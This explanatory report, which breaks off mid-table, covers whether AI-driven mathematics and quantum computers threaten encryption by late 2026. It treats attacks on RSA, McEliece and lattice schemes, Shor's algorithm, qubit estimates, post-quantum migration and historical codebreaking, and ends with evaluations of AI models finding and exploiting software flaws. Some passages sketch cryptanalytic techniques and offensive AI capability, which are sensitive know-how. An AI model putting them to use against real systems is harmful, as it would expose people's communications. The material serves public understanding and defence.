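Forging RSA signatures can be easier than factoring. Researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria found an attack that works if the attacker has temporary access to a device that applies the private key to any number it receives, without padding. After a very large number of queries, the attacker can forge signatures without learning the key. For 1,024-bit keys this takes about 2^65 operations, compared with 2^80 for factoring, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует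 факторизации* (2026), a Russian news report. The researchers carried out the attack using the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core. For 2,048-bit keys the number of operations falls to about 2^90, which is still impractical.

The researchers wrote all the code by hand, and one of them, Nadia Heninger, said AI would "almost certainly" make the attack cheaper. About a month later, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with researchers at the same two institutions, had improved the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600. They also showed that padding no longer protects a signature if the attacker controls about half of the data in the signed block. Another Russian report, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), says that keys of 2,048 bits or more are not under threat. Standards bodies retired 1,024-bit keys years ago, but military and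 industrial equipment often stays in use after the standards it was built to are retired.

### McEliece

McEliece encryption is based on error-correcting codes. In June 2026, *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing* (Hemmert, 2026) improved on the known ways of finding a private key, but the computation required was still well above the designers' security target. In August, *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai et al., 2026) presented a comparatively fast way to tell a McEliece public key from random data. This shows that the public key has a pattern that someone might exploit, though it does not reveal the private key.

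Others tried to exploit the pattern within weeks. One author proposed a way to derive the private key from it, but Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, objected that experiments contradicted one of the proposal's assumptions. By 2 October researchers estimated that finding a key would take less work than the designers had claimed. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Classic McEliece* that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, advised against new deployments, although no practical attack exists. The estimates are preliminary, and it is unclear how much AI contributed to them, so the McEliece case is better evidence of how quickly confidence in an old scheme can fall than of what AI can do.

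### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means setting yes-or-no switches so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition gives a required position for at most three switches and is met if at least one of them is in its required position. With n switches there are 2^n settings to try. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis holds that in the worst case every method takes time exponential in n.

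Hours later Anthropic said its own model had found a nearly identical proof. Both models had finished their proofs on 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, called the coincidence a complete shock. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes a similar coincidence that July, when two teams using the same AI model posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography about three hours apart. A government that found a code-breaking method with AI would have to expect that a rival with a similar model might soon find it too.

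The new algorithm beats exponential time by very little. A version of the proof that a computer has checked puts the running time at roughly 2 to the power

n × (log log n)² / √(log n)

times an unknown constant in the exponent, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. Suppose the constant is one and the logarithms are to base two. Then, leaving aside tiny puzzles, this bound drops below 2^n only when there are more than 2^65,536 switches. OpenAI's paper claims a sharper bound, with log log n in place of its square, which under the same assumptions would drop below 2^n at 65,536 switches.

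This is a major result for the theory of computing, but it breaks no cipher. The search for an AES key can be written as a 3-SAT puzzle, but that puzzle has thousands of variables. With n that large, a method slightly faster than 2^n steps would still take far longer than trying all 2^128 keys. The result has already affected cryptography, though, because researchers have used it to design algorithms for ordinary computers that attack structured lattices slightly faster.

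Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*. They had not announced a verdict by early December. Critics objected that OpenAI had picked its own experts to work on the proof before publication.

### The lattice attack of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which an internal research version of Claude had produced. One describes an attack on module lattices, the regular kind on which ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA depend. It needs a large quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as

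n^(poly(k) log n)

In this formula, n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and k, the rank, is the number of blocks. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, has k = 2 and n = 256, which multiply to give the 512 in its name. If k stays fixed, this running time is quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

It is tempting to put the real numbers into the formula. The base-two logarithm of 256 is 8, and 256^8 is 2^64, which is few enough steps for a government to manage. That would mean the standard had practically fallen, but the calculation is wrong for several reasons:

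- It leaves out poly(k), which stands for some polynomial in k and multiplies the exponent. If poly(k) came to 16, for example, the cost would be 2^(64 × 16), or 2^1024.
- The formula also ignores constants in the exponent and further factors that grow with the size of the input.
- It describes how the work grows as n grows without limit, which doesn't settle the cost at any particular n.

After using AI models to help make the attack as efficient as they could, the review group estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, under assumptions that favour the attacker. For ML-KEM, this is much slower than guessing the 256-bit secret that the two parties share, which would take at most 2^256 tries.

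The result matters because enlarging the blocks would slow this attack much less than it would slow an exponential one. Doubling n from 256 to 512 would double the exponent in an exponential attack. Here it raises the square of log n from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by only about a quarter. However, the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. The group expects improvements to the attack in the near future and leaves open whether they will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

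*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack on the mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the regularity that the new method exploits. Some of its results also strengthened the theory behind them. The group considers this meaningful evidence that these schemes can withstand quantum computers. A capable AI's failure to find an attack is some evidence of security, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the AI searched. The group has asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

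### How far to extrapolate

Nobody disputes that the published attacks leave today's systems intact. People disagree about how much longer that will last.

One reason to expect worse is that an AI can test a proposed attack on a small version of a scheme and find out within hours whether it recovers the key, without waiting for an expert. Expert labour has also become much cheaper. At $100,000 for a result like the one on HAWK, a government could pay for a thousand such attempts with $100 million. Green argues that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key encryption, even old ones such as factoring, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Green also sees no sign of a ceiling on the models' abilities. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worries that the lattice attack points to a weakness that technology will eventually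 be able to exploit. He speaks of "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

Most of the successes so far, however, were on young schemes, small keys or shortened ciphers, which are much easier targets than the systems in use. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that the lattice attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth". He welcomes the attempts because he thinks schemes earn trust only when the people with the best tools have tried to break them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members include Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, a leading expert on lattices, recommends continuing to adopt the new standards. Green warns against thinking that the models are already superintelligent. In his experience, they help with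 advanced research up to a certain point and then suddenly stop being useful, although they keep getting further before that happens. Like Schneier, he expects symmetric ciphers to hold up much better than public-key schemes.

Both sides have a point, because some weakened schemes are much closer to being broken than others. The computation needed for the lattice attack would have to fall by a factor of more than 2^900 before anyone could run it. The HAWK attack roughly halved an exponent in a single advance. A similar advance against a scheme with 128-bit security would leave about 2^64 steps, which a government could probably carry out if each step took little computation. A steady trend in published results might therefore give little warning of a break. The companies that produced these results also choose what to publish and benefit from looking capable, so they probably under-report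 failures.

The evidence suggests there will be more attacks on public-key schemes, especially new ones, but it is too thin to predict when any scheme in use will be broken. It gives little reason to expect a break of AES.

### Who checks the results

Mythos Preview took a week to find the AES attack. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic expects human experts to become a bottleneck as models produce results faster than people can study them. Green adds that models are good at producing real results but even better at producing misleading ones that look real.

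Attacks that can be run don't need a mathematician to confirm them. To check the HAWK attack, for example, one can generate a key, run the program and see whether it finds the key. A government could test a practical attack the same way, so the bottleneck in expert review may delay an attacker much less than it delays researchers who want to know which schemes to trust.

When nobody can test a result by running it, the companies rely on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean certifies only that a conclusion follows from precisely stated definitions, so a proof can pass even if those definitions don't mean what people think they mean. Suppose someone proved in Lean that a computer can find a factor of any whole number in one step. If the formal definition of "factor" included 1, the proof would be correct but useless, because 1 is a factor of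 every whole number.

So someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim. When Anthropic published the lattice papers, only AI models had made that comparison, and no independent mathematician had checked the proofs. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the Lean proof covers only the weaker of the two running times. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that this would still be enough to refute the hypothesis. The review group, which includes Williams, already called the result a refutation in a statement published five weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

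Experts can respond quickly when a claim looks dangerous. On 6 August, according to fprox in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a quantum algorithm that, if correct, would have threatened some lattice schemes. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August three researchers had proved that no repair to Simon's argument could make the algorithm work. But experts could not set aside their other work like this for hundreds of AI-written papers at once.

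### What remained unbroken in early December 2026

No laboratory had publicly demonstrated a break of RSA by 30 November, according to Business Standard's *Explained*, but rumours had spread late that month that an AI company had broken it. Aaronson had written that he kept hearing of a fast factoring algorithm, but he later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026). Elon Musk said several people had told him that a laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit keys, and the BSI began to look into it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called such claims irresponsible and said that a real break would be a security crisis without recent precedent.

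By early December no published result had recovered a key from full AES, factored a 2,048-bit RSA number, or broken ML-KEM or ML-DSA at the sizes in use. No one had shown that a mathematical attack discovered by AI had exposed a real message or forged an order. Outsiders could not assess the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that month but did not publish. The attack that came closest to equipment in service was the RSA forgery, which people devised without AI. They tried it on commercial security modules that organisations use to guard their keys, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*.

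## Quantum computers and the replacement of today's encryption

Quantum computers offer another way to break public-key encryption, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to run it against real keys. A superhuman AI could help an attacker use this method only by reducing the size of the machine needed or by making it easier to build.

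### Factoring 15 with Shor's algorithm

Eight ordinary bits hold one number between 0 and 255. Eight quantum bits, or qubits, can hold a combination of all 256 numbers, called a superposition, and a calculation on the qubits acts on every number in it. But reading the qubits gives only one number, at random, so a quantum algorithm has to make useful numbers much more likely than useless ones.

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding how often a sequence repeats. For 15, it goes like this:

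1. Pick a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Raise 7 to the powers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and divide each result by 15. The remainders are 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, and so on. They repeat every four steps, so the period is 4.
3. Halve the period and calculate 7², which is 49. Since 7⁴ leaves the remainder 1, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (49 − 1) × (49 + 1), or 48 × 50.
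4. Find the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, which is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15, which is 5. These are the factors.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period. For a 2,048-bit number, the period may be hundreds of digits long, so stepping through the sequence to find it would take far too long.

Shor's original version uses twice as many qubits for the power as the target number has bits, so factoring 15, a four-bit number, takes eight qubits for the power (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*). The machine puts these qubits in a superposition of every power from 0 to 255 and calculates all the remainders together. If it then reads the remainder and gets 4, the powers left in the superposition are 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254, which are four apart. Reading the power at this point would give only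 one of these values and lose the spacing.

Instead, the machine applies a quantum Fourier transform, a calculation that turns regular spacing into a frequency. The only possible readings are now 0, 64, 128 and 192. A reading of 192 gives 192/256, or 3/4, and the denominator, 4, is the period. A reading of 64 also gives 4. A reading of 128 gives 1/2, but 2 can't be the period because 7² leaves a remainder of 4, not 1. A reading of 0 gives no information. In either of these last two cases, the user runs the machine again. Some starting numbers also fail (14 leads only to the useless factors 1 and 15), but a random choice works at least half the time.

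### Elliptic curves and AES

In elliptic-curve schemes, the private key is a number k, and the public key is the point Q = kP, which is a published point P added to itself k times. A quantum computer can calculate uP + vQ for a superposition of all pairs u and v. The result stays the same when u increases by k and v decreases by 1. A quantum Fourier transform detects this repetition, which reveals k.

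Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of the same security level, so they are easier for a quantum computer to break (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*).

Nobody has found a repetition of this kind in AES. The general quantum method for searching keys, which Lov Grover published in 1996, needs about as many trials as the square root of the number of keys. This reduces AES-128 from 2^128 trials to about 2^64, but the trials have to run one after another. At a million trials a second, much faster than the machines described below could manage, they would take nearly 600,000 years. Sharing the work helps little, because a million machines would be only a thousand times faster than one. AES-256 would still take about 2^128 trials. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum computer can search an unstructured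 list faster than Grover's method, so an AI would have to find a weakness in AES itself to do better.

### How large a machine an attacker needs

Qubits are unreliable. The resource estimates for superconducting machines assume about one error in every thousand operations, but factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations. Engineers therefore plan to spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and constantly check them for errors.

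In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. Six years later Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, made the same assumptions about the hardware and needed fewer than a million qubits, running for less than a week. His budget shows where they go:

- 1,280 logical qubits sit idle most of the time. At 430 physical qubits each, they take up 550,400.
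- 131 logical qubits are in active use. They need 1,352 physical qubits each, or 177,112.
- The work area, which includes the space for preparing Toffoli gates, takes another 170,352.

The total is 897,864, which he rounds up to a million. Each run takes about 12 hours, and the attacker should expect to need nine or ten.

The twentyfold reduction came entirely from better methods. An approximate form of arithmetic avoids ever holding a full 2,048-bit number, and other techniques pack idle qubits more tightly and reduce the resources needed for Toffoli gates. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) attributes a factor of about four to better circuits and the rest to better use of the hardware. Gidney saw no way to achieve another tenfold reduction without assuming different hardware.

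Since then, researchers have made estimates for an easier target or for different hardware. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. Their circuit needs 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, which would take 18 to 23 minutes at 15 microseconds each.

The same month, researchers at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic published a much lower estimate of the number of qubits needed. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu et al., 2026) proposes using lasers to move atoms so that any qubit can interact with distant ones. This allows much denser error correction, with about three physical qubits in memory for each logical one. However, operations on atoms are slow, and by the paper's timing figures, the 10,000-qubit machine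 in the title would take between two and three years to break one elliptic-curve key.

In October, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that breaking RSA would take 22,593 qubits. Most of them work at Alice & Bob, a company that builds "cat qubits", which resist one of the two main kinds of error. Their design needs qubits that go about a century without an error of that kind. They acknowledge that even two months, which would be enough for a smaller test problem, is far beyond anything measured so far. If the qubits went only an hour without such an error, the machine would need about 45,000 of them.

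| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time per key | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting, each qubit linked to its neighbours |
| Gidney | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Babbush and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Same |
| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 11,961 | 264 days | Movable atoms |
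| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, many operations at once |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA, 2,048 bits | 102,000 | 97 days | Same |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA, 2,048 bits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |

Existing machines are much smaller. Cain and colleagues report that atom-based processors have run error-corrected computations on up to 500 qubits. Another experiment held 6,100 atoms in place but did not compute with them. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, put the largest machines of any kind at a few thousand error-prone qubits in late 2026.

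For an intelligence agency, a quantum computer's running time matters as much as its size. With forward secrecy, each conversation has its own key, so the machine has to break each key separately. At ten days per key, it could decrypt 36 conversations a year; at 20 minutes per key, it could decrypt about 26,000. A slow machine would be more useful for forging signatures than for reading conversations, because a single signing key can stay in use for years.

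### What AI can and can't speed up

AI may already have helped with error correction. *The Qubit Threshold*, a post on thesythesis.ai, reports that Robert Huang of the Oratomic team used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to improve the codes that protect the qubits and the programs that detect errors. Huang said the first version had been "about a thousand times worse". His colleague Dolev Bluvstein told Time magazine there was "no question" that AI had sped up the work. The post is a second-hand account based on a magazine article, and it notes that the published paper does not mention AI's role in the main results. It is hard to say how much of the saving people would have found without AI. Babbush and colleagues also mention that others have used AI to search for better codes.

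People found a twentyfold saving in six years, and an AI that is superhuman at mathematics would probably find more. The circuits are still improving. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) describes one that breaks a 256-bit key with 835 logical qubits, compared with about 1,200 for Google's. By its formula, it needs roughly 2.2 billion Toffoli gates, about 25 times as many as Google's, so it would run much more slowly.

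But somebody still has to build the machine. Even if error correction took no extra qubits, which is impossible, the machine would need 835 logical qubits, more than the 500 that Cain and colleagues report. Those qubits would also have to complete billions of operations without an error. Cain and colleagues think better codes might halve the size of their smallest machine again, but that shrinking it much further would need better hardware or more compact algorithms. They see more room to cut the running time.

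The hardware problems are practical. Atom-based machines need intense laser light to link their qubits accurately, and so far this has worked only on regions of a few hundred qubits. The ten-day estimate also depends on checking for errors every thousandth of a second, but each check took several times longer in a recent experiment. Chip manufacturing leaves some qubits defective. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's million-qubit figure assumes a chip with no defects.

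AI may well bring forward a working quantum attack on encryption, but there is no good evidence that it could produce one overnight. An AI could suggest better chip designs or help tune a quantum computer, but engineers would still have to build, cool and test each version. A new factoring method for ordinary computers would be much more sudden, because its owner could start using it the same day.

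### Google's secret circuit

Babbush and colleagues did not publish their circuit, arguing that a detailed design could help attackers. But they also argued that people who overestimated the size of machine required might put off replacing their encryption. So they published the circuit's size and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why.

The team wrote a program that checks whether a circuit correctly adds points on the elliptic curve, the step of the attack that requires the most computing resources. The program tests the circuit on 9,000 random inputs that depend on the circuit itself, so the team could not choose inputs that happened to work. The proof shows that a circuit of the stated size passed, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

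Google's secrecy gained little time. In June, Schrottenloher published a full design that uses slightly fewer Toffoli gates than Google's and needs 1,192 qubits for the main step, compared with Google's 1,175. He said he was following the field's usual practice of making results reproducible. Still, Google has shown that a laboratory can hold back its best method, and a government might not even announce that it had one. Outsiders who rely on published estimates may therefore think a break is further away than it is.

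### Harvest now, decrypt later

Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and store it until they have a quantum computer that can break the key exchange, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The recordings would also be useful to someone whose AI found a fast factoring method.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, suggested a simple test. If the years a secret has to last plus the years it will take to replace the encryption add up to more than the years until that encryption is broken, some secrets will come out too early.

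Suppose a navy has to keep its submarine designs secret for 25 years and will finish replacing its encryption at the end of 2033. The last message sent with the old encryption has to stay secret until 2058. If an enemy can break the old encryption in 2040, that message will be readable 18 years too soon. Everything else the navy sent about the designs between roughly 2015 and 2033 would also still be sensitive. Finishing the replacement in 2028 would protect five years of messages, but nothing can protect those an enemy has already recorded.

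An order to move a ship tomorrow is different. It matters only if the break arrives before the navy has replaced its encryption.

The date when quantum computers will break today's encryption is a guess, so the test is mostly useful for identifying who should hurry to replace it. The test also assumes that the enemy recorded the traffic and kept the right part of it. Later sections discuss the separate question of how much old secrets are worth to an enemy.

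### How far the replacement has got

NIST's draft timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve schemes after 2030 and forbids them after 2035. Gidney supports these dates because he does not want security to depend on quantum computing progressing slowly, although he does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030. Google and Cloudflare have set themselves a deadline of 2029, according to thesythesis.ai. Australia's signals intelligence agency wants organisations to have a detailed plan by the end of 2026.

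The advice became more urgent around the time of Anthropic's lattice papers. The NSA told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum schemes "immediately", according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Knodel adds that the NSA issued a joint statement with the National Cyber Director and the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and that a group of technology companies backed it the same day. One good reason not to wait, given by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is that a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the old schemes than to run the new attack on their replacements.

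Web traffic has moved to post-quantum encryption fastest. Information Age reports that about two-thirds of the traffic on Cloudflare's network uses it, close to the 73 percent of browser connections mentioned earlier. Almost all of this traffic uses ML-KEM, which browsers and large web companies can adopt with a software update. Progress elsewhere is uneven. An Australian survey found that about a quarter of the systems it tested still used only the old encryption, and another assessment put the share not yet upgraded at 60 percent.

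Military equipment changes more slowly. GPS III satellites have a design life of 15 years, so one launched in 2026 should still be flying in 2041, six years after NIST's final deadline. The NSA has warned that some devices can't change the signature check on their built-in software at all. The larger size of the new signatures is also a problem. The version of ML-DSA that the NSA requires produces signatures of 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature. A radio link running at 2,400 bits a second would need about 15 seconds to send the new signature and a fifth of a second to send the old one.

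Armed forces publish little about how far they have got in replacing today's encryption. The equipment most exposed to a quantum computer is probably whatever uses public-key signatures to check new software or public-key exchanges to set up links. Radios with preloaded symmetric keys would not be at risk.

### Whether to keep the old encryption as well

Most post-quantum web connections are hybrid. The browser and the site agree on one secret using an elliptic-curve scheme and another using ML-KEM, then combine the two into a single key. An attacker who learns only one secret can't calculate the key.

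Engineers disagree about whether to drop the elliptic-curve half. In mid-2026 the body that sets internet standards voted on whether to allow ML-KEM alone in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein opposes the proposal in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, and compares the elliptic-curve layer to a seatbelt. He notes that the reference software for ML-KEM has needed three rounds of emergency patches because attackers could learn secrets from how long it took to run. He also argues that attacks on lattices keep improving. For example, a 2010 paper estimated that breaking a certain lattice would take 2^150 operations, but later work lowered the estimate so much that designers moved to much larger lattices.

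Bernstein quotes a defender of using ML-KEM alone, who says that no known attack exploits ML-KEM's structure to beat the general attacks on lattices. Bernstein cites a February 2026 paper on a claimed attack of this kind, though it saves only a few bits. Supporters of ML-KEM alone also argue that hybrids are more complicated and that engineers will eventually have to remove the old half, which will be worthless once a large quantum computer exists. The NSA did not require hybrids when it set its post-quantum rules in 2022.

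Hybrids look like the better choice against a superhuman AI mathematician. If the AI found a weakness in the lattice half that an ordinary computer could exploit, the elliptic-curve half would keep messages secret until someone built a large enough quantum computer. A hybrid needs little extra data, since a typical elliptic-curve public key adds 32 bytes to an ML-KEM key of more than 1,000. It would fail if the AI broke both halves, but they depend on different mathematics.

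Hybrids also give engineers time to replace a broken scheme. Thoughtworks recommends building systems so that engineers can swap algorithms without rewriting everything else. It recommends starting with a list of where an organisation uses encryption, which many organisations do not have. However, an attacker who can forge the signature on updates may be able to install their own software before the update with the new algorithm arrives. Hash-based signatures are a sensible safeguard for updates because they need only a one-way function, and the NSA already recommends them for this purpose.

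## Getting at secrets without breaking the mathematics

Most attackers who want to read encrypted messages don't try to break the cipher. A message is readable on the sender's device before encryption and on the recipient's device after decryption. Someone also has to write the software, make the keys and deliver the equipment, and attackers can target any of these steps. Schneier points out in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that cryptography needs software, an operating system, hardware, a network and users, and that each of these adds weaknesses the mathematics does not have.

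### Ways around a cipher

There are many routes, and attackers have used all of these:

- Programmers make mistakes in cryptographic software. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library, became public in 2014. It let anyone on the internet read scraps of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key.
- Devices with a poor source of randomness make predictable keys.
- Thieves and traitors take keys. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985.
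- Spyware on a phone or computer copies messages before encryption or after decryption. An attacker can also break into a supplier, which then unknowingly delivers the hostile software to its customers.
- Hardware leaks signals, because a machine's timing, power use or radio emissions can depend on the key or the message. During the Second World War an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that an encryption machine was causing spikes on an oscilloscope across the laboratory, and the spikes turned out to reveal the message.
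- People fall for tricks. In 2025 Google reported that hackers aligned with Russia had persuaded users of Signal to link their accounts to a device the hackers controlled, which then received a copy of every new message. Signal's encryption had worked exactly as designed.

Poor randomness is the least obvious of these, but the small numbers used earlier show how it works. Suppose two devices start from the same random numbers and both pick the prime 53. One publishes 3233, which is 53 × 61, and the other publishes 3127, which is 53 × 59. At full size, factoring either number alone would be infeasible, but finding the largest number that divides both would be easy. Subtracting 3127 from 3233 gives 106. Dividing 3127 by 106 leaves a remainder of 53, and 53 divides 106 exactly, so the shared prime is 53. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues applied this idea to public keys collected from across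 the internet and recovered the private keys of about one in 200 of the servers that offered secure web connections, without any advance in factoring.

### Venona

Soviet diplomats and spies in the 1940s used the one-time pad, the only cipher with a proof of secrecy. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook, which gave a four-digit number, and then added digits from the pad without carrying, so that 8 plus 7 made 5. Only two copies of each page of the pad were supposed to exist, one for the sender and one for the recipient.

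In early 1942, with the German army not far from Moscow, the Soviet office that made the pads printed extra copies of some 35,000 pages, probably because it could not keep up with demand. It bound the duplicates into pads for different users, so a trade official's shipping report and a spy's message might be encrypted with the same page, and neither sender could have known.

US Army codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia began work on the Soviet traffic in February 1943. That autumn one of them, Richard Hallock, tested whether any messages had been encrypted with the same key page. Trade messages often began with standard phrases, so his team used punched-card machines to compare the openings of about 10,000 of them. They found several matching pairs.

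To see why a match was so useful, suppose that two clerks used the same pad digits, 5962:

- One clerk encrypted the code number 3817 and got 8779.
- The other encrypted 6240 and got 1102.
- An analyst subtracts 1102 from 8779 without borrowing and gets 7677. This is also the difference between 3817 and 6240, because the pad digits cancel.
- If the analyst guesses that the first message begins with a standard phrase whose number is 3817, the second number has to be 6240.

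The analysts still had to work out what the code numbers meant. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reconstructed much of the codebook from context, and in December 1946 he read a two-year-old message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The project helped identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs and the British diplomat Donald Maclean, who also spied for Moscow. By the time it ended in 1980, codebreakers had read all or part of about 3,000 messages out of hundreds of thousands. They read nearly half of the messages the Soviet intelligence station in New York sent to Moscow in 1944, but less than two percent of those from 1945.

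Moscow learned of the project in the late 1940s from its agents, including William Weisband, who worked at Arlington Hall, but by then it could do nothing about the messages already sent. A modern computer would do Hallock's search almost instantly, and an AI might reconstruct the codebook in days, but neither would be able to read messages enciphered with key pages that the Soviets had used only once.

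### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments that did not build their own. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had made his fortune selling a portable machine to the US Army during the Second World War. In the 1950s he informally agreed with his friend William Friedman, an American codebreaker, to sell his best machines only to countries Washington approved. When the company moved from mechanical to electronic machines, the NSA designed the inner workings of the new model, which went on sale in 1967. Its output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA to find the pattern.

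In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. They sold secure machines to some countries and weakened ones to others. More than 120 countries bought its machines over the decades, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. In the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on them.

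Few of the company's employees knew. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined in 1978, noticed weaknesses and designed a much stronger algorithm. The company shipped about 50 machines with it before her managers intervened. Some customers were suspicious too. Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing, and Iran was soon buying from the company again. Germany sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the business going until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in 2020 from the agencies' internal histories.

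Sound mathematics did not protect the Soviets, whose cipher was perfect but whose keys were printed carelessly, or Crypto AG's customers, who trusted a design they could not check. But the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, so Washington learned little directly from the operation about the rivals it feared most. AI may make this kind of deception harder, since a government with a capable model could examine the equipment it buys more thoroughly than Iran could in 1992.

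### What AI could hack by December 2026

Anthropic says that in early tests, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software it examined, including several major cryptographic libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use for encryption. Anthropic has not published a list of the programming errors in these libraries. They may have mattered more in practice than the model's mathematical attacks on HAWK and shortened AES, because people were using the faulty code. A flaw in a library can expose every program that relies on it, though a corrected version can also protect them all.

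The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public series of measurements of AI hacking ability. Models succeeded at under 9 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about half by 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level tasks in the spring of 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, while no model could solve any a year earlier.

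AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but in February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. At the faster rate, getting from 16 minutes to eight hours would take nearly two years. But by May 2026, eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was completing every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. However, there were only six of these tasks, and human experts had timed themselves on only a few of them. A test on which a model gets nearly the highest possible score also can't show how much further its ability goes.

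For longer attacks, AISI builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step:

| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
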